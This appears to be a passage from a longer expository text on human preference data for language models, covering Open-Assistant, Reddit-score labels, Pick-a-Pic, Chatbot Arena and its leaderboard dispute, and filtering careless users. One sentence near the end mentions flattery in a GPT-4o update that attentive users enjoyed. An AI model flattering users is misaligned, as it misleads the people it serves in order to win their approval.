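The team trained models from three open families, Pythia, Falcon and LLaMA, and put them through four kinds of automatic test. The first is an average over seven standard sets of reading and reasoning questions. For the second, the Vicuna rating, a language model judges the replies and an Elo calculation turns its verdicts into points. OpenAI Evals is a broad collection of tasks, and HumanEval checks whether the programs a model writes actually work. These are the scores that Kilcher and colleagues published, and higher is better throughout:

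| Model | Training on Open-Assistant data | Questions | Vicuna rating | OpenAI Evals | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | None | 60.33 | | | |
| Pythia 12B | Supervised | 60.28 | 997 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Falcon 40B | None | 72.29 | | | |
| Falcon 40B | Supervised, top-ranked threads only | 74.04 | 1192 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Falcon 40B | Supervised, mixed with other datasets | 74.40 | 1053 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
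| LLaMA 65B | None | 67.24 | | | |
| LLaMA 30B | Supervised | 68.03 | 979 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| LLaMA 30B | RLHF | 68.51 | 1068 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | None | | 1110 | 0.87 | 0.72 |

Kilcher and colleagues write that models trained on the data consistently beat the models they started from. The gains on the question tests were small, though. Falcon gained about 2 points, and Pythia's score fell by 0.05. The fine-tuned LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters scored 0.8 points above a LLaMA model more than twice its size that had not been fine-tuned.

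Question tests are also a poor measure of steering, which is meant to make a model answer requests well rather than know more. The other three tests come closer, but the team left the starting models out of them because they don't suit models that haven't learned to follow instructions. The table therefore doesn't show how much the volunteers' data improved a model's conversation, which was the project's goal.

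The team trained one of its two Falcon models only on the conversation threads that volunteers had ranked highest. It trained the other on about 88,000 examples, roughly a third of them Open-Assistant conversations and the rest from five other datasets. The model trained on top-ranked threads earned a higher Vicuna rating than GPT-3.5-turbo, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT. But it scored only 0.09 on HumanEval, an eighth of GPT-3.5-turbo's score, and the model trained on the mixture did better on both HumanEval and OpenAI Evals.

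Kilcher and colleagues suggest that these results may conflict because automatic tests are unsuitable for language models, or because different models and data produce different abilities. They also report that some users found the Open-Assistant models less robotic than commercial ones and good at creative writing and social media posts. These accounts are anecdotal, and people who try a volunteer project's chatbot may be inclined to like it.

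### The missing comparison with ChatGPT

The first version of the paper made a bolder claim. People who compared replies from the Pythia model and GPT-3.5-turbo had preferred Pythia's 48.3% of the time and GPT-3.5-turbo's 51.7%. On these figures, a 12-billion-parameter model that anyone could download was almost as good as ChatGPT.

Hahn reported that some of the preference probably reflected Open-Assistant refusing fewer requests than ChatGPT. Most people will choose a mediocre answer over a refusal. A few prompts with unusually favourable results also raised the figure, which fell to about 40% without them. Jeremy Howard, founder of the research group fast.ai, criticised the claim that Open-Assistant was the first complete open-source chat model able to compete with GPT-3.5-turbo.

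Votes collected elsewhere were much less favourable to Open-Assistant. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023) used 13,000 votes from a website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. It rated Open-Assistant's Pythia model at 928 points, seventh of 13 models, and GPT-3.5-turbo at 1155. According to *Chatbot Arena Compares Chatbots Side by Side*, a lead of 200 points corresponds to winning 76% of matches. With its 227-point lead, GPT-3.5-turbo should win about 79%, leaving Open-Assistant 21% instead of 48.3%.

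The two results may be for different versions of the model. LMSYS also noted that the ratings of open models had dropped slightly after stronger competitors joined. Neither explanation seems likely to account for such a wide gap.

The same ratings suggest that human-written replies alone gave Open-Assistant no decisive advantage. Vicuna, which learned from replies that ChatGPT wrote, scored 1083, enough to beat Open-Assistant in about 71% of matches. Alpaca, which also learned from model-written replies, scored 904, slightly below Open-Assistant. Both started from the pretrained model LLaMA, while Open-Assistant started from Pythia, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

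The revised paper, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2023, leaves the 48.3% result out of its abstract and refers instead to improvements on standard benchmarks. Its list of appendices includes no preference study. The criticism is a plausible reason for the change. Hahn had also complained that the first version contained no evaluation beyond people's preferences, and the revised paper adds a table of automatic tests that addresses this.

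### Why reinforcement learning added little

Reinforcement learning gave InstructGPT large, uniform gains over supervised fine-tuning, but its effect on Open-Assistant's LLaMA model was mixed. The model gained 89 points on the Vicuna rating, which corresponds to winning about 63% of matches against the supervised version. It gained half a point on the question tests, stayed level on OpenAI Evals and got worse at programming.

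Kilcher and colleagues suspected that at least part of the gap could have come from having volunteers rank one another's replies, whereas OpenAI's annotators had ranked outputs of the model that OpenAI was about to train. They planned to test this by collecting rankings of their own models' outputs.

A shortage of labels is another possible explanation. Contractors for InstructGPT ranked at least four outputs for each of 33,207 prompts, producing at least 199,000 comparisons, about six times as many as in Open-Assistant's finished trees. Open-Assistant's comparisons were also spread over 35 languages. But by the formula Aouad and colleagues proposed, six times as many labels would raise the best possible improvement by only about 8%. Unless the formula is badly wrong at this scale, a shortage of labels explains less than the mismatch between human and model text.

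Part of the difference may also come from how the models were measured. OpenAI had people compare InstructGPT's outputs with those of other models, so it measured what reinforcement learning had trained the model to improve. Of Open-Assistant's four tests, only the Vicuna rating also compares outputs, with a model as the judge, and it is the only one that rose clearly. Volunteers' rankings may not reflect whether code runs, since a volunteer may prefer the code that reads better and the procedure did not require anyone to run it.

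### Who the volunteers were

Open-Assistant's many contributors may not have been a varied group. The team surveyed volunteers through Discord and received 270 answers, from about 2% of all contributors. Of those who answered, 89.1% were men, and the median age was 26. Kilcher and colleagues warn that people who used Discord and were active at the time of the announcement were the most likely to answer, so the true proportions may differ. The tastes of the most active contributors also count for more in the data than a survey of individuals would suggest, because they gave the most judgements.

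Most of the messages were in English or Spanish, and these two languages together with Russian, French and Italian made up over 83% of the total. Publicity helps explain the large share of Spanish, as the paper thanks Carlos Santana for promoting the website on a large scale to Spanish speakers. The dataset covers 35 languages, but a developer working in one of the less represented ones would find only a few conversations to train on.

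Kilcher and colleagues also tested the political leanings of a model trained on the data by asking it standard questions several times each and taking the majority answer. Its positions were more balanced and varied than those that earlier research had found for ChatGPT. The team calls the result very preliminary, and it doesn't show that the contributors were politically balanced.

In the survey, 95.6% of respondents agreed that they were glad to have contributed, including 81% who strongly agreed. About 81% thought the website made clear what to do, and 62% found the tasks enjoyable, although 41% found them repetitive. Open-Assistant was the first community project that 111 of the 270 respondents had contributed to. People who had given up in frustration were less likely to see the survey, so these figures mainly describe those who stayed.

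Only 59% of Open-Assistant contributors agreed that the messages they had rated or ranked were of really high quality. The team warned that the trained models might behave unsafely and recommended using them only for academic research.

The Apache 2.0 licence let anyone use the data for any purpose, including commercially. The European Open Source AI Index's *Open Assistant* records that the team also released its code and the trained Pythia model, and that the text used to pretrain Pythia is public. Outside researchers could therefore repeat every stage of the work, which they cannot do with InstructGPT. The LLaMA versions were more restricted because Meta's licence prohibited commercial use.

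### The end of the project

On 24 October 2023, Kilcher announced in a video that Open-Assistant was shutting down. According to Willison's *OpenAssistant is Completed*, Kilcher considered the project a success because other teams had used its dataset in training, but said that running the infrastructure and moderation teams had become more work than the organisers could justify. The project's description, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, now lists Open-Assistant as completed.

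Volunteers gave their time for free, but the project had other costs. More than 200 people contributed code, and somebody had to keep the website, databases and moderation queue working every day. Redmond AI donated the computing power for training, and Stability AI and Hugging Face donated the computing power for running the models publicly. Because the project paid nobody, it had few ways to keep this help if interest faded.

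A post on Open-Assistant's GitHub page gives another reason for stopping: many of the contributors had lost interest and left after doing a great deal of work. The writer's role in the project is unclear, but the published figures fit this account. The final dataset, oasst2, contains 13,854 finished trees with 135,174 messages, according to the project's OpenAssistant page on Hugging Face. Contributors finished 10,968 trees in the first three months of collection. Over the next six months or so they finished about 2,900 more, at roughly an eighth of the earlier monthly rate.

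Part of this drop may come from a change in what the organisers asked for. The trees in the final release average 9.8 messages, compared with 8.4 in the first, so some later effort went into longer conversations. The team was also busy with its models and its public chat service. Still, recruitment had depended on public attention from the start. Kilcher and colleagues link surges in new contributors to YouTube videos about the project, and OpenAssistant's blog remarked on how many such videos appeared after the April release.

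Open-Assistant planned to train a model, have volunteers rank its replies, and use the new rankings to train it again. By the time it had models worth ranking, volunteers had spent their most enthusiastic months writing the first dataset. A company could have paid for more labels, but Open-Assistant could only ask people who had already contributed as much as they wanted to.

### How other teams used the data

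The best-known reuse of the data came within weeks of its first release. *QLoRA* (2023) introduced a method for fine-tuning large language models with a fraction of the usual memory and demonstrated it by training a family of chatbots called Guanaco on a selection from oasst1. The paper reported that the largest, with 65 billion parameters, achieved 99.3% of ChatGPT's performance. When people compared pairs of chatbot replies, the two largest Guanaco models earned ratings that implied a 30% chance of beating GPT-4.

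Guanaco did so much better than Open-Assistant's own Pythia model partly because it started from a stronger base model. Its largest version had more than five times as many parameters as Pythia. The volunteers' examples could show a model what a good answer looks like, but could not give it knowledge or skill it lacked. A very small amount of this data was sufficient when the starting model was good enough. The evaluation somewhat favoured Guanaco, since one of the two sets of test questions came from Open-Assistant's own data.

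*QLoRA* stressed that Guanaco was the only leading chatbot in its comparison not trained on proprietary data, because Open-Assistant's guidelines forbade the use of GPT models. This was the strongest practical argument for human-written replies, since a company that trains on another company's outputs may be breaking that company's terms of use. Open-Assistant's data made this risk much smaller, although some volunteers had ignored the ban on GPT models.

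Researchers were still using the data three years later. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) is about artificial preference data that protects the privacy of the people behind the original labels. In one of its tests, a judge picks the more helpful of two responses to queries from Open-Assistant. Work of this kind uses Open-Assistant as a common benchmark rather than to build a finished chatbot.

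### Volunteers after Open-Assistant

Later projects asked volunteers for less work, or for something that paid annotators rarely supply. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, organised Aya, a collection of prompts and replies from fluent speakers of 65 languages. In February 2024 it released about 204,000 examples from roughly 3,000 contributors, who could write a new example, edit an existing one or rate somebody else's. Editing a weak reply is usually quicker than writing a good one, and volunteers can start from a draft by a machine or a translator.

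Aya's advantage was in the languages it covered. A company can buy English labels from many suppliers, but far fewer can find fluent speakers of Yoruba or Telugu at short notice. Those speakers also had a reason to take part, since existing models worked poorly in their languages. Aya mainly produced examples for models to imitate, which addressed the problem of who writes the replies but did little to meet the need for comparisons between a model's own outputs.

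Argilla, a maker of labelling software, and Hugging Face took a different approach in the same year. They began a series of community collections by asking volunteers to rate the quality of prompts from 1 to 5, a task that takes seconds. A little over 300 volunteers rated about 10,000 prompts. Since a model can write replies to a good prompt, the organisers needed people only to choose the prompts.

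In a later collection from the same series, volunteers compared pairs of images that models had generated from the same prompt, and the organisers published about 10,000 pairs. Open-Assistant had once planned to collect labels on models' outputs in this way for text. Images suit unpaid work because people can compare two of them quickly, much as contractors compared short video clips in 2017.

### A contest in place of reviewers

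Reviewing and ranking made up 36 of the 45 tasks behind a typical Open-Assistant tree. *Crowd-SFT* (Sotiropoulos, Valapu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to judge contributions without having people check each one. The method divides contributors into groups and fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each group's examples. An evaluation picks the best copy, which becomes the starting point for the next round. Contributors earn points according to their group's rank. With three groups, members of the first-place group get 3 points each, the second 2 and the third 1.

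This is crude because a careless person in a strong group gets as many points as everyone else in it. The researchers therefore compared the points with Shapley values, a standard method from game theory for dividing credit fairly. A person's Shapley value is the average amount they add over every order in which the participants could join. Suppose a model improves by 2 with Ann's examples alone, by 4 with Ben's alone and by 10 with both. Ann adds 2 if she comes first and 6 if she comes second, so her value is 4. Ben adds 4 or 8, so his is 6. Exact values quickly become impractical to compute as the number of people grows, so a simple points system would be useful if it came close to them.

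Sotiropoulos and colleagues tested the points in a simulation without human participants or language models. They represented each user by their tastes in film genres, taken from the public MovieLens dataset, and the model by a point in the same space. One user, chosen at random, played the expert whose tastes the model was supposed to match. In each round, the program moved each group's copy of the model towards the average of its members' tastes. The expert then picked the copy nearest to their own tastes as the winner, but chose wrongly 5% of the time.

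After 100 rounds, points matched Shapley values most closely when the program grouped users partly at random. Fixed grouping rules tended to preserve early luck because they kept putting the same people together. With every grouping method, the match got worse as the number of users rose from 10 to 100. Open-Assistant had more than 100 times as many contributors as the largest simulation, so this kind of points system might be least fair in large projects, which need it most.

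A second experiment did train language models to write Reddit comments with a particular emotion, using 100 example comments for each of 28 emotions. Training one model on more examples helped little after the first 66. Using three competing copies over three rounds reduced the average distance from the target by 55% for neutral comments, 20% for disappointment and 5% for nervousness, compared with one model trained on all 100 examples.

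The paper's abstract reports the 55% figure, which is the best of the three. The same measure was used to choose the winning copy in each round and to judge the final result, which favors any method that picks a winner. By the method's arithmetic, the winning copies trained on only about 70 of the 100 examples, so some of the gain came from selection rather than extra data. But the whole contest took nine rounds of fine-tuning instead of one, and the extra computation would matter for a large language model.

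Both experiments assume honest participants and a target that a program can measure. The researchers name tests with real people, including dishonest ones, as the next steps. The target is the harder problem, because nobody can write a program that measures how helpful a chatbot is. People would have to compare the groups' models in every round. Lee estimates that reliably judging a single pair of copies takes about 263 judgements if one copy's replies win 60% of the time. Copies trained on similar examples would often differ by less and so need more judgements.

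## Collecting labels from people who are already voting

Open-Assistant asked people to do extra work, and its supply of labels shrank when they lost interest. Other projects have used choices people make anyway. Readers of web forums vote on comments, and people who generate pictures pick the ones they like. Visitors to a comparison website vote for one of two chatbots, and ChatGPT sometimes shows its users two answers and asks which is better. Developers can collect these labels without recruiting or paying anyone, but the people providing them are not screened or trained.

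### Reading preferences from Reddit scores

Reddit is made up of thousands of forums, called subreddits, where users vote comments up or down. A comment's score is 1 plus its upvotes minus its downvotes. Researchers at Stanford turned these scores into the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which holds 385,563 preference labels from 18 subreddits on subjects such as baking, engineering and law. Each label covers two comments that answer the same question.

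A comment with a higher score isn't always the one readers liked more, because early comments have more time to collect votes. Suppose 1,000 people see the first comment on a question, and 3% upvote it. The second comment appears later, so only 600 of them see it, and 4% upvote it. The first comment gets 30 upvotes and the second gets 24, although readers liked the second one more.

The dataset therefore includes a pair only if the later comment has the higher score. If 6% of the 600 readers had upvoted the second comment, it would have had 36 upvotes against 30 from a smaller audience, and the most likely reason is that readers preferred it. Pairs in which the earlier comment scored higher give no label, even though the earlier comment was often the better one. (One line of Stanford's description states this rule backwards, and *Data Checklist* (2024) repeats the slip. The data files record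 how many seconds later the preferred comment appeared, and that number is never negative.)

The researchers left out posts with a score below 10 and comments that nobody had upvoted, and took at most 50 comments from any post. Even so, 50 comments can form up to 1,225 pairs, while a complete ordering of them contains at most 214 bits of information. Stanford warns that a reward model can easily overfit because the same comment appears in many pairs, as happened with the rankings for InstructGPT. *VPO* (2024) describes a limit of five pairs per post as the convention.

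Stanford trained a reward model with 3 billion parameters on these labels and Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. It predicted 72.8% of the held-out labels correctly, compared with 72.0% for a model about a quarter of the size. Accuracy varied from 65% to 80% between subreddits. Stanford warns that a reward model trained on one subject, such as cooking, does poorly on an unrelated one, such as cars.

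On the cooking subreddit, dropping some of the labels made a reward model more accurate on most of the test data. The model was trained only on pairs where one comment had at least twice the other's score, with at most five pairs per post. By contrast, Stiennon and colleagues had found that low-confidence labels from paid annotators still helped. Reddit pairs overlap so much that removing some loses little information, and a narrow gap in scores may come down to a few votes. *VPO* uses the two scores to set a target probability rather than to filter pairs, so the language model learns a stronger preference from a score of 300 against 10 than from 12 against 10.

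Researchers still train on the dataset. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses its questions on academia, baking, engineering and philosophy. An extended version, *SHP-2*, has 4.8 million labels in 129 subject areas. But like Open-Assistant's rankings, the labels in both versions compare text written by people, not a model's outputs.

### Choosing between pictures

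*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected labels on images from image generators. Users of its web application enter a description, see two images made from it, and pick one or declare a tie. The application then replaces the rejected image with a new one and asks again, until the user changes the description. Every click produces a label, and users click because they want a better picture.

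The application had gathered 968,965 choices from 6,394 users when the researchers published their paper, or about 150 per user. Open-Assistant's volunteers produced two or three comparisons each in finished conversation trees, though they also wrote and reviewed messages.

Keeping the winning image on screen makes each later choice a little more predictable. Suppose an image has beaten three others. If all the images come from the same generator and the user's taste is consistent, the next image has a one-in-five chance of being the best of the five. The choice then provides at most 0.72 bits of information instead of 1.

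The researchers had no contact with most users, so they relied on simple checks. Users had to log in with a Google or Discord account and could make only 1,000 choices, a limit the researchers raised from time to time. They banned people who judged unreasonably fast or ran several copies of the application at once. Showing two images with the option of a tie kept users more engaged and gave higher agreement than showing four images or showing two without that option.

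Kirstain and colleagues used 583,747 of the choices to train a reward model called PickScore. They started from CLIP-H, an existing model that scores how well an image fits a text, and used a loss like the one for InstructGPT's reward model, counting a tie as a 50% preference for each image. Training took less than an hour on eight GPUs.

They then tested how often PickScore predicted a user's choice on 500 new examples. It scored 70.5%, compared with 60.8% for CLIP-H and 56.8% for random guessing. Random guessing scores above 50% because the measure gives half a point when either the user's choice or the guess is a tie. Friends and colleagues of the researchers, acting as expert judges, scored 68.0%.

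Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's result "superhuman", but it beat the human judges by about 12 examples. The judges also had a harder task than the users, because they had to guess what someone else meant by a short description. Hired annotators face the same problem when they judge answers to other people's requests, which is the main argument for collecting labels from users.

PickScore also improved the images without any change to the generator. The researchers generated 100 images for each of 100 descriptions and kept the one PickScore scored highest, as in best-of-n sampling for text. Human judges preferred this image to a random one made from the plain description 71% of the time, and to the image CLIP-H scored highest equally often. The researchers left reinforcement learning against PickScore for later work.

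### Blind votes between chatbots

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website that opened in April 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Open-Assistant's model ranked far behind ChatGPT in the site's early votes. A visitor types any prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models, and can continue the conversation before voting for the left answer, the right answer, a tie or "both are bad". The site names the models only after the vote.

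The operators use the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the votes into a ranking, with one score for each model instead of one for each output. To reduce the number of votes needed, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024, *Chatbot Arena*) prefer to show pairs of models whose relative strength is most uncertain, which are usually close in quality. They discard conversations that reveal a model's name or maker. They also test for abnormal voters by comparing each visitor's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models.

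By January 2024 the site had about 243,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. The site, Arena, is now a company run by Angelopoulos, whose *$100M in eight months* gives totals of 82 million votes and 700 million conversations. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (29 June 2026) reported that the company had reached $100 million in annualised revenue.

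A vote can also help train a reward model if the trainer has the prompt and both answers. Outsiders can get these for only a small share of the votes. The operators' public log of August 2024 contains 1.8 million votes but no prompts or answers, so outsiders can use it to reproduce the ranking but not to train a model that takes text as input. LMArena's *Fueling the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform* reports 50 million votes in the months after May 2025 and 145,000 openly released records, about one for every 345 votes.

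### The dispute over private tests and unequal data

Companies that run models on Arena get more of its data than the public does. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of about 2 million votes on 243 models and argued that Arena's rules favoured a few large companies. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses.

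Their first complaint is that companies could privately test several unreleased versions of a model on Arena under false names and publish only the best. Between January and March 2025, the researchers identified 27 such versions from Meta, which was preparing to release Llama 4, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories.

Publishing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because every score is partly luck. Singh and colleagues submitted the same Cohere model twice and got scores of 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Their margins of error were around 20 points, which implies a typical error of about 10. With that error, the best of 10 identical versions would score about 15 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20.

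The paper's simulation found a much larger gain, about 100 points for 10 versions, though elsewhere the paper gives about 50 points for 20. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread between versions. A gain of 100 points from 10 versions would require a standard deviation of about 65 points. LMArena estimates that luck adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this gain shrinks towards zero as people vote on the released model.

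LMArena is probably right about the luck, since new votes reduce the effect of a lucky start. But voters also like some versions better than others, and new votes don't remove that advantage. Two versions of another Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059. LMArena sees no harm in this, because it thinks a good test should help companies find their best model. Singh and colleagues reply in effect that a company with 27 attempts can find the version that best suits Arena's voters, while a company with one attempt can't.

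According to The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims*, Meta acknowledged that it had entered a version of Llama 4 optimised for the leaderboard, and the ordinary version did significantly worse when Meta submitted it.

LMArena says that its testing rules have been public since March 2024 and that any developer can submit as many versions as capacity allows. It also says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Willison objected that the operators' first replies, on social media, didn't address what he found most interesting, which was that a company could test dozens of models and quietly withdraw all but the winner. In its longer response, LMArena promised that when a company had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000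 new votes arrived.

The second complaint matters more for training. A company that runs its own model receives every prompt Arena sends to that model. Developers whose models run on other companies' servers can ask for 20% of the data involving their models, including the votes. Developers collect more data when their models appear more often. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of all contests, while no model from Reka, a smaller company, exceeded 3.3% on any day. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%.

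LMArena replies that it shows the best models more often because users want to see them, and that the largest companies often have several of the best. It also disputes a figure of 8.8% for open models and gives 40.9% instead. Most of the gap comes from different definitions of "open". Singh and colleagues attribute 8.9% of the data to fully open-source models and another 29.7% to models whose developers published only the parameters, or 38.6% in total.

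To find out whether the data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the same number of examples, but varied the share that came from Arena. GPT-4o then judged their answers to 500 difficult Arena prompts against those of Llama 3.1 8B:

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena prompts | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
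| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge scores fell slightly. LMArena points out that the judge was a model rather than human voters. Singh and colleagues had anticipated this objection, noting that results on these 500 prompts correlate at 98.6% with Arena's human rankings.

However, the three copies learned by imitating examples and never trained on anyone's choice between two answers, so the experiment shows that knowing what Arena's visitors ask is valuable, but not how much the votes add. Past prompts are useful partly because many recur. In Cohere's sample, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

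### Choices inside chat products

A company with its own chatbot can collect votes without Arena. ChatGPT occasionally shows two answers to the same request and asks the user to pick one. The user knows what the request meant, and the answers come from the company's own models. But some users will click either answer just to get on with their work, and the company can't check them with test questions because it doesn't choose what they ask.

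Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to identify the careless users from their choices alone. The two answers come from different models, A and B, and A is known to be better on average. Careful users should then choose A more often than careless ones. If p is the share of people who would prefer A's answer after reading both, a user picks A with probability

1/2 + η × (p − 1/2),

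where η is the user's attentiveness. A user with η = 1 judges properly every time, and a user with η = 0 flips a coin.

If careful judges would prefer A 74% of the time, a user with η = 0.98 picks A about 73% of the time and a user with η = 0.2 about 55%. Over 50 choices, they would pick A roughly 37 and 27 times. Because of chance, a cutoff of 32 would misclassify about one user in ten.

The company doesn't know in advance how many users are careless. The method starts with a guess about the mix, uses it to estimate each user's attentiveness, revises the guess to fit those estimates, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. It also requires knowing how much better A is. If people pick A 60% of the time, they could be fully careful users comparing two similar models, or careless users with η = 0.2 comparing a perfect model with a useless one. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language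 experts judge a few tens of pairs to find out.

They tested the method with simulated users. Each of 400 users made 50 choices, for 20,000 labels in all. A reward model made the choice when a user was paying attention, and a coin made it otherwise. Cai and Li then used direct preference optimisation to train a 7-billion-parameter model, first on all the labels and then only on those from the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. The table gives the trained model's win rate against the same model before training:

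| Source of prompts | Mix of users | All labels | Most attentive 80% of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 80% careful, 20% careless | 63% | 67% |
| UltraFeedback | Attentiveness varies smoothly | 58% | 64% |
| HelpSteer3 | 80% careful, 20% careless | 67% | 73% |
| HelpSteer3 | Attentiveness varies smoothly | 67% | 68% |

Removing a fifth of the users raised the win rate by 1 to 6 percentage points, even though the model had fewer labels to learn from. The best fraction to remove is larger when more of the users are careless.

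The gain disappears when both answers come from the same model. Careful and careless users then choose A equally often, and filtering left the win rate at 59%. When Cai and Li instead removed users by their true attentiveness, which is known only in simulation, the rate rose to 67%. The method is therefore in tension with the need for on-policy labels, because identifying careless users requires a second, different model. Using answers from two versions of one model is a compromise, but the more similar the versions are, the more choices each user has to make before the method can judge them.

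The simulation is also an easy test of the method, because the users behave exactly as the formula assumes and all the careful ones agree with one reward model. A real user may genuinely prefer the weaker model's shorter answers and would be scored as careless. The filter also would not have prevented the flattery in the GPT-4o update, since attentive users can enjoy flattery.

### What a free label costs

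The four sources differ in what people compared and in how much outsiders can use:

| Source | Labels | What people compared | Available to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | 385,563 | Comments written by people | All of them |
| Pick-a-Pic | 968,965 in the 2023 paper | Images from several generators | Over a million in a later release |
| Arena | 82 million by June 2026 | Answers from two chatbots | 1.8 million votes without text, and a much smaller number with it |
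| Choices in ChatGPT | Not public | Answers from OpenAI's models | None |

Reddit labels cost the least, because people had already written the comments and cast the votes. The other sources have to generate something for people to judge. Pick-a-Pic made about one new image per choice. Arena's totals come to one vote for every 8.5 conversations, since most visitors who chat don't vote, and some chat with only one model. If each conversation produced two answers of 270 tokens, roughly the average length in early 2024, Arena would generate about 4,600 tokens per vote. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, that would cost less than 5 cents, compared with $1 for a paid judgement in the earlier budget.

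Computing is only part of the expense of collecting votes, because people vote where they get something in return. Arena gives visitors free access to leading models, and Pick-a-Pic gave them free images, using computing power donated by Stability AI and a Google programme. A research group without such support can't easily copy either project, whereas anyone can download forum votes. A company with a popular chatbot already has users and pays to answer them, so it only has to generate one extra answer for each extra label.

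### How steady the votes are

Free votes are noisy, partly because the voters haven't been trained as annotators. Reddit votes also influence each other because scores are public. Stanford cites research showing that a high score attracts more upvotes, so 300 upvotes may reflect far fewer than 300 independent opinions. The timing rule doesn't correct for this. Arena's votes are blind and cast separately, and Chiang and colleagues found that they agree well with those of expert judges.

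Votes on the same models also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of unchanged models from May 2023 to August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Across 14 pairs with many votes in both years, that share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

Individual voters grew harsher over time, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first vote than newcomers in 2023. The rise remained after the researchers accounted for the language and difficulty of the prompts. They suggest that people got used to better models and raised their standards. But among 2024 votes that named a winner, the share won by the stronger model didn't change.

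People's standards change over time, which is a good reason to collect comparisons instead of verdicts on single outputs. A thumbs-down from 2023 and one from 2024 reflect different standards, so mixing them trains the reward model to score similar answers differently. A choice between two answers from 2023 still means much the same a year later, although the models that produced them may be too old for the comparison to be worth training on. Chen, Zheng and Zhu show that developers can correct single verdicts by having people judge some unchanged models in every period and subtracting the drift in those ratings.

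### Who votes and what they like

People who vote for their own reasons don't represent the public. Stanford notes that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and from developed, Western, English-speaking countries. Arena attracts developers, and Singh and colleagues cite a set of 33,000 Arena prompts with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. English made up over 80% of Arena's prompts at the start and about half by January 2025, so the mix of voters also changes over time. Model developers who want a particular group's opinion have to recruit its members and pay for labels again.

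Pick-a-Pic's users wrote their own descriptions and judged images by their own tastes, which vary. A single reward model trained on all the votes tends to give the heaviest users the most influence. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses the dataset's user identifiers to train a separate reward for each of its 631 most active users. Few other public datasets have enough choices per person for this.

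Voters also reward appearance. *Data Checklist* found that some, but not all, of the signal in the Reddit labels lies only in the difference in length between the two comments. PickScore often chose more attractive images than CLIP-H did, though these sometimes matched the description less well. On Arena, longer answers with headings and lists tend to win votes. In August 2024 LMSYS, which then ran the site, began publishing a ranking that corrects for length and formatting.

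Correcting a ranking is easier than correcting a reward model. A statistician can estimate how many points headings add to a model's score and subtract them, but over-optimisation can still exploit any bias left in a reward model. Votes also don't measure accuracy. Stanford warns that the preferred Reddit comment isn't necessarily the more accurate one. According to Mehr News' *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی*, an Iranian news report, Arena added a separate measure of factual accuracy in 2026.

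### Consent and privacy

Pick-a-Pic's users explicitly agreed to have their choices published, and the researchers replaced account names with anonymous identifiers. Arena's visitors accept terms of use that allow the operators to release their data. Reddit's users gave Stanford neither kind of permission. The Stanford researchers collected the comments under Reddit's terms for automated access, without a written agreement with Reddit, and they note that the comments belong to the people who wrote them. Someone who upvoted a baking tip in 2019 could not have foreseen that the vote would train a reward model. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, observe that many people whose writing goes into training data are unaware of it.

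Even people who consent may not expect how their votes are later used. Arena's voters joined a free research project, and their votes now support a business. LMArena (2026) lists OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that use its evaluations to improve their models. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Arena's paid service also gives customers samples of the underlying feedback. The company says this revenue keeps the public site free and independent, and its chief executive has told the technology podcast Latent Space that nobody can pay to join or leave the leaderboard.

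The checks that make free votes reliable also depend on recognising the voters. Arena identifies them by their network addresses, and the public log contains a scrambled version of each address. Chen, Zheng and Zhu used these identifiers to follow about 24,500 voters for at least a month each. Cai and Li's method also needs a record of each user's choices, which a chat product stores with everything else the user has asked.

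## Paying a chosen crowd and publishing what it says

People who vote on Reddit or Arena are self-selected, as were Open-Assistant's volunteers, most of whom were young men. A project that pays can decide whom to ask, record who they are, and keep them at tasks few people would do for fun. Companies routinely buy labels this way but seldom publish them. A group led by researchers at Oxford, a team at Meta and a team at NVIDIA have published theirs. The Oxford and Meta teams wanted a range of opinions, while NVIDIA mostly wanted expertise.

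### Who rates changes which model wins

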